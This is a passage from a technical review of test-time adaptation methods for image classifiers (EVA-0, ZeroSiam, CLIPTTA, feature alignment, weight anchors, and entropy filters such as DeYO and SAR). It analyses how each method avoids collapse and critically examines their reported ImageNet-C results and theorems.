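The size of the loophole depends on the classifier head. The mean logit is $\bar w \cdot h + \bar b$, where $h$ is the feature vector entering the head, $\bar w$ is the average class weight vector, and $\bar b$ is the average bias. Adaptation usually leaves the head unchanged, so it can move the mean logit only if $\bar w$ is not zero. Training with softmax cross-entropy tends to keep $\bar w$ small, because the class gradients sum to zero and weight decay shrinks the initial value of $\bar w$. A head trained with a separate binary loss for each class has no such tendency, and its logits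 can have a large negative mean.

An operator can compute $\bar w$ from the stored weights before adaptation. Subtracting each image's mean logit before measuring the norm would close the loophole for both methods. EVA-0's decentering instead subtracts a running average over images, after the rescaling.

### Tests of the rescaled entropy

Only one test without backpropagation in the EVA-0 study isolates the effect of scale normalisation. Rescaling alone raised a zeroth-order optimiser's average accuracy on ViT-Base, by an amount that Chen and colleagues call significant but show only in a plot. Results for the other tests without backpropagation are reported exactly, but each of those tests changes something else as well. With backpropagation, rescaling alone raised accuracy on ResNet50-GN from 23.8% to 31.7% when images arrived sorted by class, about the same as the unadapted model's 31.4%.

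One of these tests covers models whose weights are inaccessible, so only the input prompts can change. Chen and colleagues compared entropy-only FOA, the evolution strategy that searches for good prompts, with a version of EVA-0 that adapts prompts using only its modified entropy. They ran both on ViT-Base with different numbers of forward passes per image.

| Forward passes per image | FOA, entropy only | EVA-0, prompts only |
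|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% | 64.1% |
| 8 | 57.6% | 65.2% |
| 14 | about 55% | 65.7% |
| 20 | about 55% | 65.8% |
| 26 | 55.9% | 66.1% |

A larger search made FOA worse and EVA-0 better, which is more informative than the gap between them at any one budget. This pattern would be expected if the modified entropy is a better guide to accuracy. But EVA-0 also includes decentering and uses SPSA instead of CMA-ES, while FOA takes its predictions from the most confident candidate. The comparison therefore supports EVA-0's combination of changes but does not show how much rescaling contributed.

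In a second test, Chen and colleagues used their objective in CAZO, the zeroth-order method that adjusts its disturbances to the curvature of the loss. They kept CAZO's adjustable parameters and its way of drawing disturbances. With three forward passes, the new objective raised average accuracy on ViT-Base from 61.9% to 67.3%. Ordinary CAZO reached 65.2% with five passes, so changing the objective improved accuracy more than adding two passes did.

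This comparison also changed how CAZO explores, giving each image its own random vector instead of sharing one across the batch. In EVA-0 on ResNet50-GN, that change alone raised accuracy from 41.3% to 44.9% with the same objective. The new objective also includes decentering. The published comparison does not rule out that individual random vectors account for all of CAZO's 5.4-point gain. Any remainder could come from scale normalisation, decentering or their interaction.

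Changing the objective alone can fail in long runs. On ResNet50-GN, a zeroth-order optimiser with the modified entropy, including decentering, scored 39.5% with resets but only 29.2% in the continual run, below the unadapted model's 31.4%. Giving each image its own random vector raised these scores to 41.1% and 30.8%, but the continual score was still below the unadapted model's. When Chen and colleagues also added the pull towards the source weights, the continual score rose to 41.6%. Rescaling the logits removes one incentive to move in a harmful direction, but random steps can still move the weights far enough to do damage.

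## Stopping collapse onto a few classes

A scale-invariant loss can still reach its minimum when a model gives every image the same class. Before adaptation, the logits of ViT-Base have an average norm of 32.44. If the model instead gave every ImageNet image a logit of 32.44 for "geyser" and zero for the other 999 classes, the average norm would be the same, but the entropy of each prediction would be below $10^{-9}$.

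In the EVA-0 study, Chen and colleagues measured how much this lowers accuracy. They adapted ResNet50-GN by backpropagation to images sorted by class, and added two changes to the entropy loss, one after the other.

| Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.4% |
| Plain entropy (Tent) | 23.8% |
| Entropy with scale normalisation | 31.7% |
| Entropy with scale normalisation and decentering | 48.0% |

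Scale normalisation only brought accuracy back to the unadapted level, while decentering added another 16.3 points. The study has no run with decentering alone, so part of that gain may depend on using both together.

Most of the benefit comes from corruptions on which entropy minimisation fails outright. Accuracy on fog was 1.9% with Tent and 60.9% with both changes. DeYO, which discards unreliable images, averaged 39.4% on the same stream, 8.6 points less than the method with both changes. That gap comes from zoom blur, fog and elastic distortion, where DeYO scored 5.0%, 0.8% and 19.0%. The two methods have the same average on the other 12 corruptions.

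### Subtracting the average output

Decentering removes whatever the model's recent outputs have in common before computing the entropy. For each batch, EVA-0 does the following:

1. The model computes the logits and predicts from them directly, so decentering never changes a prediction by itself.
2. The algorithm rescales the logits and subtracts the centre $c$, a vector with one number per class that it has kept from earlier batches.
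3. It applies softmax to the result, computes the entropy and updates the model.
4. It moves the centre towards the batch's average logits $\bar o$, so that $c$ becomes $m\,c + (1-m)\,\bar o$.

Chen and colleagues set $m$ to 0.9 for ViT-Base and to 0 for ResNet50-GN. With $m = 0$, the centre is presumably the average of the previous batch.

The idea is adapted from DINO, a 2021 method by Caron and colleagues that trains vision transformers without labels. In DINO, a student network learns to match a teacher network. Subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs stops one output from dominating.

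In the next example, the classes are cat, dog and fox, and a corruption has added (4, −2, −2) to the logits of every image. The example omits the rescaling step.

| Image | Logits | Prediction | Logits minus centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6, −3, −3 | cat | 2, −1, −1 |
| Dog | 3, 0, −3 | cat | −1, 2, −1 |
| Fox | 3, −3, 0 | cat | −1, −1, 2 |

The average of the three logit vectors is (4, −2, −2), which equals the bias. With plain entropy, a descent step on the dog image raises "cat" at a rate of 0.148 and lowers "dog" at 0.135, so it reinforces the error. Once this average is subtracted, the step raises "dog" at 0.247 and lowers "cat" at 0.124. The model still predicts "cat" for this image at first, but repeated updates can correct the prediction.

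Decentering also changes the loss of a fully collapsed model. If every image has the same logits, the centre comes to equal them, and subtracting it leaves a vector of zeros. The entropy is then $\ln C$, the highest possible value instead of the lowest. However, the centre lags behind the model. With $m = 0.9$, it takes seven batches to absorb half of a sudden bias, so a bias that grows quickly could still lower the loss for a while.

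### Rewarding varied predictions

An older remedy adds a term to the loss that rewards variety across the batch. SHOT, a 2020 method by Liang and colleagues, combines such a term with entropy minimisation. For $N$ images with predicted probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ and their average $\bar p$, the usual form is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i) - H(\bar p)$$

The first part is Tent's loss, and the second lowers the total when the average prediction is spread over many classes. The negative of $L$ is the mutual information between the image and the predicted class, which measures how much the image determines the prediction. A collapsed model has $L = 0$, because both parts are zero. A confident model that predicts all $C$ classes equally often has $L = -\ln C$, so collapse is no longer a minimum.

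This calculation needs a batch with more images than there are classes. The average of 64 confident predictions has an entropy of at most $\ln 64 = 4.16$, well below the $\ln 1000 = 6.91$ of a uniform distribution over ImageNet's classes. Mummadi and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the predictions. With each new batch, it becomes $0.9$ times its old value plus $0.1$ times the batch's average. Their term is the KL divergence between this running average and an assumed class distribution. If the assumed distribution is uniform, the term has the same effect as maximising the entropy of the average.

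### When one class really does dominate

Rewarding varied predictions is misleading if the stream lacks variety. Take a batch of 64 photographs of deer. If the model confidently labels all of them "deer", $L$ is zero. If it confidently labels half of them "fox", $L$ drops to $-\ln 2$, or −0.69, so the wrong labels give a lower loss. A running average helps only if the classes balance out over the period it covers. Mummadi and colleagues' version can use the true class frequencies in place of a uniform distribution, but an operator rarely knows them.

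Decentering has the same weakness in principle. The loss above can also be written as

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

which rewards each prediction for differing from the average. Decentering compares each image with an average too, but does so in the logits. If all the deer photographs have the logits (6, 0, 0), the centre settles at (6, 0, 0) and the entropy is at its maximum of 1.10. Changing half of them to (0, 6, 0) moves the centre to (3, 3, 0) and lowers the entropy to 0.21. Nor does the model have to be near such a split for an update to do harm. With the centre at (6, 0, 0), an image with the correct logits (5, 0, 0) becomes (−1, 0, 0) after subtraction, so the update lowers its score for "deer".

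The damage was small in the tests. The 48.0% in the ablation comes from a stream sorted by class, which should be a hard case for decentering. On ViT-Base, the full EVA-0 method scored 66.0% on sorted images and 66.7% on shuffled ones, but it also uses feature alignment and a pull towards the source weights, which may have helped.

The sorted stream may explain part of this. Each class lasts for only 100 images, and with $m = 0.9$ about two thirds of the centre's weight comes from the last ten batches, or 640 images, so the centre mixes several classes. This mixing can't explain the result on ResNet50-GN if the centre there is the average of just one batch. Chen and colleagues report no test in which the same class dominates throughout, such as an hour of footage showing only deer.

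### Two outputs from one set of features

ZeroSiam makes no assumption about class frequencies. Its design comes from BYOL and SimSiam, which train networks without labels by making the representations of two altered copies of an image agree. A network could satisfy that objective with a constant output. To prevent this, both methods put a small extra network, the predictor, on one branch and a stop-gradient on the other. ZeroSiam creates two branches without altering the image or running the network twice:

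1. The network computes the features $h$ of an image once. The classifier head turns them into the target probabilities $p^r$, which supply the prediction.
2. The predictor, a single linear layer that starts as the identity, transforms the features. The same head turns the result into the online probabilities $p^o$.
3. The algorithm computes the loss

$$L = H(p^o) + \alpha\, D\big(p^o, \mathrm{sg}[p^r]\big), \qquad D(p, q) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

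4. Backpropagation updates the predictor and the normalisation parameters. Because of the stop-gradient, the gradient flows only through the online branch.

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in all their experiments except in a test of this setting. At first, the two outputs are equal and $D$ is zero, so the normalisation parameters move as they would under Tent. They argue that a shortcut is simple enough for the predictor to learn. Once it does, the outputs differ and $D$ grows, which penalises the shortcut.

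Suppose the target logits are (2, 1, 0) and the predictor has learned only to multiply them by $s$.

| $s$ | Entropy of $p^o$ | $D$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.22 | 1.31 |

Entropy alone would keep falling as $s$ grows, but the total is lowest near $s = 1.7$ and then rises, so minimizing the total does not keep enlarging the logits.

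This penalty depends on the two branches giving different outputs. If the normalisation parameters make the model confidently predict the same class for every input, and the predictor leaves that prediction unchanged, then $p^o = p^r$ and both terms are zero. This constant output has the lowest possible loss, although Chen and colleagues write that their design rules out constant outputs as minima. Any protection against collapse has to come from the path the updates take.

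### What the ZeroSiam theorem proves

Theorem 1 in the study concerns this path. It assumes that a small change in the network's parameters causes a proportionally small change in its features, that the loss is smooth, and that the learning rates are small enough for each step to lower the loss.

According to the theorem, when $\alpha = 0$, the entropy of the online branch changes faster than that of the target branch, and the entropy curves downwards most steeply in the direction of collapse. The proof of the faster change works only if the ratio of the smaller learning rate to the larger exceeds a bound. Chen and colleagues argue that a higher learning rate for the predictor can always ensure this. But once the predictor's rate is the larger of the two, raising it further lowers the ratio, so the argument fails.

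With $\alpha > 0$, the theorem states that the entropy of the online branch stays above a positive minimum. The proof gives

$$H(p^o) \;\ge\; H(p^r) - D \;\ge\; -\ln\big(1 - (C-1)\delta\big) - \frac{H_0}{\alpha}$$

where $H_0$ is the loss at the start and $\delta$ is a lower limit on the probability that the target branch gives to any class. This step already assumes that the target branch hasn't collapsed, and the target branch is the one that makes the predictions. The proof also treats the loss as a fixed function, although the target changes with every update.

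The bound is positive only if

$$\alpha > \frac{H_0}{-\ln\big(1 - (C-1)\delta\big)}$$

The right-hand side is always at least 1, because $H_0$ is the entropy of the initial prediction ($D$ starts at zero) and the denominator is a lower bound on the entropy of any prediction that gives every class a probability of at least $\delta$. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the default of $\alpha = 1$, and the evidence for ZeroSiam comes from its experiments. With 1,000 classes, an initial entropy of 3 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the theorem would require an $\alpha$ of about 3,000.

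### ZeroSiam on sorted and misclassified images

Chen and colleagues tested ZeroSiam on five networks, using severity 5 images sorted by class. Its average accuracy was 52.9%, compared with 43.1% for DeYO, 30.9% for Tent and 29.0% without adaptation. ZeroSiam averaged 50.1% on shuffled images, so sorting by class did not lower its accuracy.

In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues adapted the models one image at a time, using only images that the source model had misclassified, and then measured accuracy on the full test set. ZeroSiam averaged 52.0%, compared with 29.8% for DeYO and 29.0% for the unadapted models. The table gives each network's average over the 15 corruptions.

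| Network | Unadapted | DeYO, sorted | ZeroSiam, sorted | DeYO, errors only | ZeroSiam, errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-GN | 30.6% | 43.9% | 51.6% | 18.9% | 46.2% |
| ViT-Base | 29.9% | 62.3% | 64.1% | 51.0% | 64.5% |
| ViT-Small | 22.9% | 43.1% | 51.5% | 42.7% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 34.7% | 33.2% | 50.3% | 28.4% | 50.6% |
| Swin-Tiny | 31.3% | 36.5% | 50.4% | 15.6% | 50.8% |

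A model can improve by becoming more confident in wrong answers, presumably because the shared normalisation parameters can undo part of a corruption even when the predicted class is wrong. Tent also sometimes improved accuracy this way, raising ViT-Base's average on the blur corruptions from 28.4% to 42.9%. But ZeroSiam lowered ResNet50-GN's accuracy on three corruptions in this test, including brightness, where it fell from 69.3% to 60.2%.

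ZeroSiam's learning rate for the normalisation layers was five to ten times DeYO's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. A test on ViT-Base addresses this problem for Tent, which ZeroSiam beat by 11 to 28 points across a range of learning rates. ZeroSiam has little advantage where the alternatives are already stable. With shuffled images on ViT-Base, it scored 62.6%, compared with 62.8% for DeYO and 63.1% for DeYO with COME.

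Experiments with the predictor on ViT-Base, again with sorted images, help to show how the method works.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tent | 47.3% |
| Fixed random predictor | 60.7% |
| Learned linear predictor | 64.1% |
| Learned two-layer predictor | 64.0% |
| Learned linear predictor, no stop-gradient | 38.5% |

With a fixed predictor, which can't learn a shortcut, ZeroSiam still achieved 13.4 of its 16.8-point gain over Tent. A difference between the branches therefore seems to matter more than the predictor's ability to absorb shortcuts. The fixed predictor made this difference large. It was the identity matrix plus random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1, so with ViT-Base's 768 features, the random part of its output is typically almost three times as long as the original feature vector.

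The stop-gradient is essential. Without it, the target also moves towards the online output. Removing it reduced accuracy to below Tent's on both networks tested, with a drop from 51.6% to 20.5% on ResNet50-GN.

The main setting to choose is the predictor's learning rate. On ResNet50-GN, accuracy was 14.3% with a rate of zero, which reduces ZeroSiam to Tent, 51.4% with ten times the normalisation layers' rate, and 45.3% with 40 times the normalisation layers' rate. Chen and colleagues suggest adapting to random noise before deployment and choosing the rate that changes the entropy of the predictions least. This method picked the best rate on ResNet50-GN without any test images. It may not work on networks such as ConvNeXt, whose predictions on noise can have the highest possible entropy whether or not the network has adapted.

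ZeroSiam can sometimes also rescue a model that has already collapsed. Chen and colleagues ran Tent on ViT-Base until the model collapsed, then switched to ZeroSiam with a randomly initialised predictor. The model recovered in four of seven cases.

### Weighting by the classes in the batch

Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPTTA*, changed the entropy so that updates weaken as one class takes over a batch. They worked with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". Ordinary entropy minimisation applies softmax over one caption per class. Their contrastive loss uses the captions of the classes predicted in the batch:

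1. The model predicts a class for each of the $N$ images and assigns each image the caption of that class.
2. For each image, it applies softmax over these $N$ captions. A class predicted for 100 images therefore appears 100 times.
3. The loss is the sum of the entropies of these distributions.

The full contrastive loss also contains the reverse comparison, from each caption to the images, but the main experiments leave it out.

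If the model predicts the same class for all 128 images in a batch, their captions are identical. Each image then has a probability of 1/128 for each caption, whatever its features are, so small changes to the model don't alter the loss and the gradient is zero. Lafon and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks to zero as a batch approaches this state.

The case of two classes, $a$ and $b$, shows how this happens. Let $q_a$ and $q_b$ be an image's ordinary probabilities, and let $N_a$ and $N_b$ be the numbers of images predicted as each class. Ordinary entropy moves the difference between the two logits at a rate of $q_a q_b \ln(q_a/q_b)$. Lafon and colleagues' gradient simplifies to the same expression with reweighted probabilities in front:

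$$Q_a Q_b \ln\frac{q_a}{q_b}, \qquad Q_a = \frac{N_a q_a}{N_a q_a + N_b q_b}, \qquad Q_b = 1 - Q_a$$

The table gives the strength of this push for an image that leans towards $a$ and one that leans towards $b$, in a batch of 128.

| Images predicted as $a$ and $b$ | Image with $q = (0.6, 0.4)$ | Image with $q = (0.1, 0.9)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 (same as ordinary entropy) | 0.097 towards $a$ | 0.198 towards $b$ |
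| 120 and 8 | 0.017 towards $a$ | 0.515 towards $b$ |
| 127 and 1 | 0.002 towards $a$ | 0.136 towards $b$ |

As more images are predicted as $a$, the push towards $a$ weakens, while the few still predicted as $b$ initially get a stronger push towards $b$. This helps if the model has wrongly favoured $a$. But if the batch consists of 128 deer and the model has mistaken eight of them for foxes, the loss reinforces those eight errors. If the model classifies every deer correctly, the loss causes no update, so it does not push correct predictions into different classes as a diversity term can.

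Lafon and colleagues compared this contrastive loss with Tent on a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, using ten updates per batch and no resets. On ImageNet-C, CLIP scored 25.5% without adaptation, 17.6% with Tent and 40.3% with the contrastive loss. The average score over ImageNet-C and three other test sets was 47.1% with Tent and 58.5% with the contrastive loss. Adding a diversity term and a memory of confident images to the contrastive loss raised its average to 59.6%.

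The diversity term on its own lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 40.3% to 38.6% but raised it on the two test sets with 100 classes. This fits Mummadi and colleagues' warning about batches with fewer images than classes, though accuracy on uncorrupted ImageNet rose slightly.

Lafon and colleagues attribute the gain partly to using a loss similar to CLIP's training loss. The weighting by predicted classes could also explain the gain, and their ablation changes both at once. The image-to-caption part of the loss needs only class scores, so applying it to an ordinary classifier could separate the two explanations.

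### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Images per update | Additional storage | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity term | More than the number of classes, unless it uses a running average | None, or one number per class | Not essential to the formula |
| Decentering | Any number | One number per class | Optional |
| ZeroSiam | Any number | About 590,000 weights for ViT-Base | Used in all tests |
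| CLIPTTA's contrastive loss | Enough to include several predicted classes | None, or a memory of past images | Used in all tests |

On ResNet50-GN, the full EVA-0 method scored between 45.2% and 45.5% with batches of 1 to 256 images, though feature alignment and the pull towards the source weights contribute to this stability. The contrastive loss gives no signal for a single image, because softmax over one caption always gives a probability of one. Lafon and colleagues report that their full method remains competitive with single images because its memory supplies other images.

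ZeroSiam's predictor has about 15 times as many weights as the normalisation layers of ViT-Base, but it adds almost no computation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, processing 50,000 images took 193 seconds with either ZeroSiam or Tent, and 280 seconds with DeYO.

Of the four, only decentering has direct test results for devices that can't run backpropagation. A forward-only version of ZeroSiam would have to replace the stop-gradient by computing $p^r$ once and holding it fixed while measuring the loss of each perturbed model. It would also have to estimate updates for far more parameters than EVA-0 does.

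## Source statistics, anchors, filters and resets

Scale normalisation and decentering change the entropy term. Other safeguards leave it unchanged, so a confident constant output still minimises it, but they limit how far the model can move towards such an output. Some tie the model's features or weights to those of the source model. Others skip images that seem unreliable or restore the source weights from time to time.

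### Matching the source features

Feature alignment adds a term to the loss that compares test features with source features. For FOA, the evolution strategy that adapts prompts, Niu and colleagues first run a small set of source images through the unadapted model. At each of its $N$ layers they record the class token, the vector from which a vision transformer finally makes its prediction. They store the token's mean $\mu_i^S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i^S$ over these images. The loss for a test batch $X$ is

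$$L(X) = \sum_{x \in X} H(p(x)) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \lVert \mu_i(X) - \mu_i^S \rVert + \lVert \sigma_i(X) - \sigma_i^S \rVert \Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the alignment. FOA also moves the final features directly, by adding the difference between the source mean and a running mean of the test features.

Suppose the features match the source statistics exactly, and an update then multiplies them all by $s$. The penalty at a layer becomes $\lambda\,|s-1|\,(\lVert\mu\rVert + \lVert\sigma\rVert)$, which grows as $s$ moves away from 1 in either direction. The alignment penalty therefore ties the features to their source scale and is not scale-invariant.

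The entropy term still favours larger features, so the result depends on $\lambda$. FOA's penalty rises steeply as soon as $s$ moves away from 1, so a large enough $\lambda$ prevents any expansion. EVA-0 squares the distances, which makes its penalty flat at $s = 1$, and the features can expand slightly until the two terms balance.

Alignment also restrains class collapse. With a linear head, the average logits depend only on the average of the final features, so keeping that average near its source value stops any one class from dominating them. This becomes a drawback when a batch contains only one class, such as deer, because its correct average feature differs from the source mean. In the EVA-0 study, FOA scored 66.3% on ViT-Base with shuffled images and 62.5% with images sorted by class.

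Adding alignment to FOA's entropy loss made a large difference on ViT-Base but hardly any on ResNet50-GN. On ResNet50-GN, Chen and colleagues measured 35.3% with alignment and 35.1% without it when they reset the model for each corruption, and 16.8% with and 16.4% without in the continual run. They used a much smaller $\lambda$ on this network (1/64 against 0.4), which may have been too weak.

Alignment requires access to source statistics. Niu and colleagues found that 32 unlabelled images are enough to estimate them for ImageNet, and the device needs to store only the means and standard deviations. But someone who downloads a trained model may have no source images, and privacy rules may forbid sharing them.

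### Alignment with a single image

The mean of a feature $h$ over a single image is $h$ itself, so the variance is $h^2 - h^2 = 0$. The standard-deviation term is then constant and gives no signal, while the mean term pulls every image's features towards the same point. FOZO and ZOA, two zeroth-order methods that align whole batches, both scored 0.1% on ResNet50-GN with a batch size of one.

EVA-0 needs a separate loss for each image even in larger batches, because each image has its own random vector. It therefore keeps running averages of the feature and of its square, $m$ and $q$, and computes how a new image would change them:

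$$\hat m = (1-\rho)\,m + \rho h, \qquad \hat q = (1-\rho)\,q + \rho h^2, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\hat q - \hat m^2}$$

The alignment loss is $\lVert \hat m - m_s \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat\sigma - \sigma_s \rVert^2$, where $m_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the source values. Chen and colleagues give $\rho$ as 0.999, but this makes sense only as the weight on the old averages, so a new image presumably has a weight of 0.001.

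The next example uses $\rho = 0.1$ to make the effect visible. A feature has a source mean of 0 and a source standard deviation of 1, and the running averages match these values. An image has a value of 3 for this feature, and the two disturbed models change it to 2.7 and 3.3.

| $h$ | $\hat m$ | $\hat\sigma$ | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 0.27 | 1.25 | 0.134 |
| 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.31 | 0.185 |
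| 3.3 | 0.33 | 1.37 | 0.247 |

The loss is lower for 2.7, so the update shrinks the feature towards the range of the source data. With resets, adding this term to EVA-0 raised accuracy from 64.6% to 66.7% on ViT-Base and from 40.7% to 45.4% on ResNet50-GN. Chen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the two terms had gradients of similar size, which requires no labels. On ViT-Base, accuracy stayed above 66% for $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 2 times the chosen value.

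### A learned model of the source features

Means and standard deviations describe the source features only coarsely. *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed description and drops the prediction entropy. A small network, trained alongside the feature extractor, estimates the score, the direction in feature space in which the source data become denser. The network learns this by predicting noise added to the features.

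At test time the score network stays fixed, and the normalisation parameters $\alpha$ change to lower

$$L(\alpha) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sg}(s(h_\alpha))^{\top} h_\alpha\big]$$

where $s(h_\alpha)$ is the estimated score and $\mathrm{sg}$ the stop-gradient. A descent step pushes the features along the score, towards regions where source images are common. Class probabilities do not appear in the formula, so greater confidence cannot lower the loss by itself.

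Five such steps raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 28.7% to 30.5% for a ResNet-50, from 46.6% to 48.2% for ViT-Large, and from 57.8% to 61.1% for ViT-Huge. For the ResNet-50, the gain was 14.6 points on fog but 0.2 on Gaussian noise. These figures compare each model with its own unadapted state, so they don't show how the method compares with Tent or EVA-0.

This loss may also have a shortcut. If the source features formed a single Gaussian cloud, the score would point to its centre from everywhere, and long adaptation would give every image the same features. If they formed separate clusters, an image's features could move into a dense cluster that belongs to the wrong class. The method also requires more than stored statistics, since the developer has to train the score network together with the feature extractor.

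### Why random updates accumulate

A model's weights can move a long way even if the loss gives them no reason to. A zeroth-order update is a random vector multiplied by a measured slope. If the true gradient is $g$ and there are $d$ parameters, the SPSA estimate $\hat g$ has an average squared length of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g \rVert^2 = (d+2)\,\lVert g \rVert^2$$

With 10,000 parameters, a typical step is about 100 times as long as the gradient step, and almost all of it is unrelated to the gradient. Over $T$ steps of size $\eta$, these unrelated parts add up like a random walk and cover a distance of about $\eta \lVert g \rVert \sqrt{Td}$. The part along the gradient covers $\eta \lVert g \rVert\, T$ if the gradient stays constant, so it exceeds the random part only after about $d$ steps.

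Averaging over 64 images with separate random vectors shortens this to about $d/64$ steps. But the gradient changes with each new corruption, and the noise continues even when the average gradient is near zero, because individual images still have nonzero gradients.

Later random steps rarely undo the drift, since a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the direction back. Backpropagation does not move the weights in directions where the loss is flat. Chen and colleagues found that, in a continual stream, the weights moved much farther from the source weights with zeroth-order updates than with backpropagation.

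### Anchoring the weights

EVA-0 limits drift with an anchor $\theta^{\text{anc}}$, a stored set of trusted weights. Chen and colleagues use the source weights as the anchor. The method uses the anchor in two places.

For one image in every 64, EVA-0 replaces the random vector used to disturb the weights with the direction from the current weights to the anchor. It rescales this direction to the usual length of a random vector and multiplies each entry by a random number between 0 and 2. One of the two disturbed models is then closer to the anchor and the other is farther away. If the closer one has the lower loss, the update moves the weights toward the anchor, and otherwise it moves them away. EVA-0 also weakens steps away from the anchor when recent updates have moved away from it more than toward it.

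The second is a weak pull after every update, where $\theta'$ stands for the updated weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\theta' + \gamma\,\theta^{\text{anc}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.001$$

If updates stopped, this pull would halve the distance to the anchor in 693 batches. It limits a random walk to about $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$ step lengths, however long the stream. Without the pull, a random walk over the 11,730 batches of the continual protocol would reach about 108 step lengths. The pull also limits steady movement in one direction to about 1,000 step lengths, so a strong pull would restrict useful learning.

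Chen and colleagues tested the components on ResNet50-GN. "Modified entropy" in the table means the entropy with scale normalisation and decentering.

| Loss | Random vectors | Anchor | Resets | Continual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Modified entropy | shared | no | 39.5% | 29.2% |
| Alignment | shared | no | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| Both | shared | no | 41.3% | 35.4% |
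| Both | shared | yes | 41.1% | 42.2% |
| Modified entropy | one per image | no | 41.1% | 30.8% |
| Alignment | one per image | no | 42.6% | 40.1% |
| Both | one per image | no | 44.9% | 40.8% |
| Both | one per image | yes | 45.4% | 45.6% |

The modified entropy alone performs worse than the unadapted model in the continual run. The anchor makes almost no difference with resets, but adds 4.8 to 6.8 points without them. Alignment also restrains drift. With one random vector per image, alignment alone reached 40.1% in the continual run, and adding the modified entropy raised this by only 0.7 points.

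The size of the anchor's benefit is uncertain because other tables in the study give 37.0% instead of 40.8% for the continual run without an anchor. The accuracies behind the 37.0% figure show damage building up. Removing the anchor lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on the first corruption and by 16.5 points on the last, where it fell to 39.5%, below the unadapted model's 52.6%. Anchor-guided disturbances alone brought the average to 43.5%, and adding the weak pull raised it to 45.6%. A pull 100 times as strong reduced it to 39.1%.

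The anchor also has to stay nearly fixed. When it moved a tenth of the way to the current weights at each update, continual accuracy fell to 40.2%, presumably because the anchor drifted with the model.

With the fixed anchor, accuracy hardly depended on the order of the corruptions. Over three orders, EVA-0 averaged 45.6% with a standard deviation of 0.04 points, while FOA averaged 18.8% with a standard deviation of 7.4. On DomainNet, which tests transfer between photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, the full method raised ResNet50-GN's average in continual adaptation from 59.2% to 62.6%, compared with 61.4% for DeYO.

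### Skipping unreliable images

Filters don't constrain the weights directly, but they limit which images are used to update them. As Press and colleagues describe ETA, a 2022 method, it uses an image only if the entropy $H$ of its prediction is below $H_0 = 0.4 \ln C$, which is 2.76 for $C = 1{,}000$ classes. The predicted probabilities must also have a cosine similarity below 0.05 to the average of all earlier predictions. ETA multiplies the entropy of each remaining image by $e^{H_0 - H}$, so the most confident images count up to 16 times as much as those at the threshold.

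The similarity test is strict enough that a small imbalance in earlier predictions can trigger it. If earlier predictions are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.032, to their average. If one class rises from 0.1% to about 0.16% of that average, a confident prediction of this class reaches 0.05 and the filter drops it. The filter therefore counters a growing bias, but it can also drop correct predictions when a class really is common.

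EATA's penalty on changing important weights has a similar drawback to feature alignment, because estimating which weights are important requires about 2,000 images that resemble the source data.

SAR is meant to limit the damage from noisy images with large gradients. Niu and colleagues could not find a reliable threshold for clipping gradients, because gradient sizes differ between models and corruptions. Strict clipping barely improved on the unadapted model, and loose clipping did not prevent collapse. They therefore filter by entropy, with the same threshold as ETA, and make the model less sensitive to the large gradients that remain. The loss is the highest entropy within a small distance $r$ of the current weights:

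$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le r} H(\theta + \epsilon), \qquad r = 0.05$$

The algorithm takes a small step that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours flat regions, where a bad update changes the loss only a little. But a collapsed model is also in a flat region, because its gradient is almost zero, so favouring flatness is not enough to prevent collapse.

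DeYO is designed to handle images on which the model is confident for the wrong reason. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) shows this problem on Waterbirds, a test set in which the background can suggest the wrong type of bird. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the most confident quarter of the images had more errors than any other quarter.

A linear classifier with two classes, 1 and −1, shows how such an image does harm. Let $v(x)$ hold an image's features and $\hat y$ the predicted class. An entropy step changes the weights in the direction $\hat y\,v(x)$. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two classes' average test features, the gap between their average scores shrinks whenever

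$$\hat y\, v(x) \cdot \Delta < 0$$

Suppose the features are shape and background, and $\Delta = (0.6, -0.8)$ because the background now indicates the wrong class. An image with features (0.2, 0.9) and a prediction of 1 gives $0.12 - 0.72 = -0.60$, so learning from it brings the classes closer together, however low its entropy.

To find such images, DeYO cuts each image into patches, shuffles them and runs the model again. Shuffling destroys the object's shape but keeps local colours and textures. DeYO uses an image only if its entropy is low and the probability of the predicted class drops enough after shuffling. On Waterbirds, DeYO raised accuracy in the worst group from 64.9% to 73.9%, while Tent lowered it to 54.1% and SAR to 53.4%.

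DeYO can still fail unpredictably. With images sorted by class, its accuracy averaged 36.0% on ViT-Base under shot noise, with a standard deviation of 25.2 points, and 39.7% on ResNet50-GN in fog, with a standard deviation of 27.4 points. This variation suggests that adaptation succeeded in some runs and collapsed in others.

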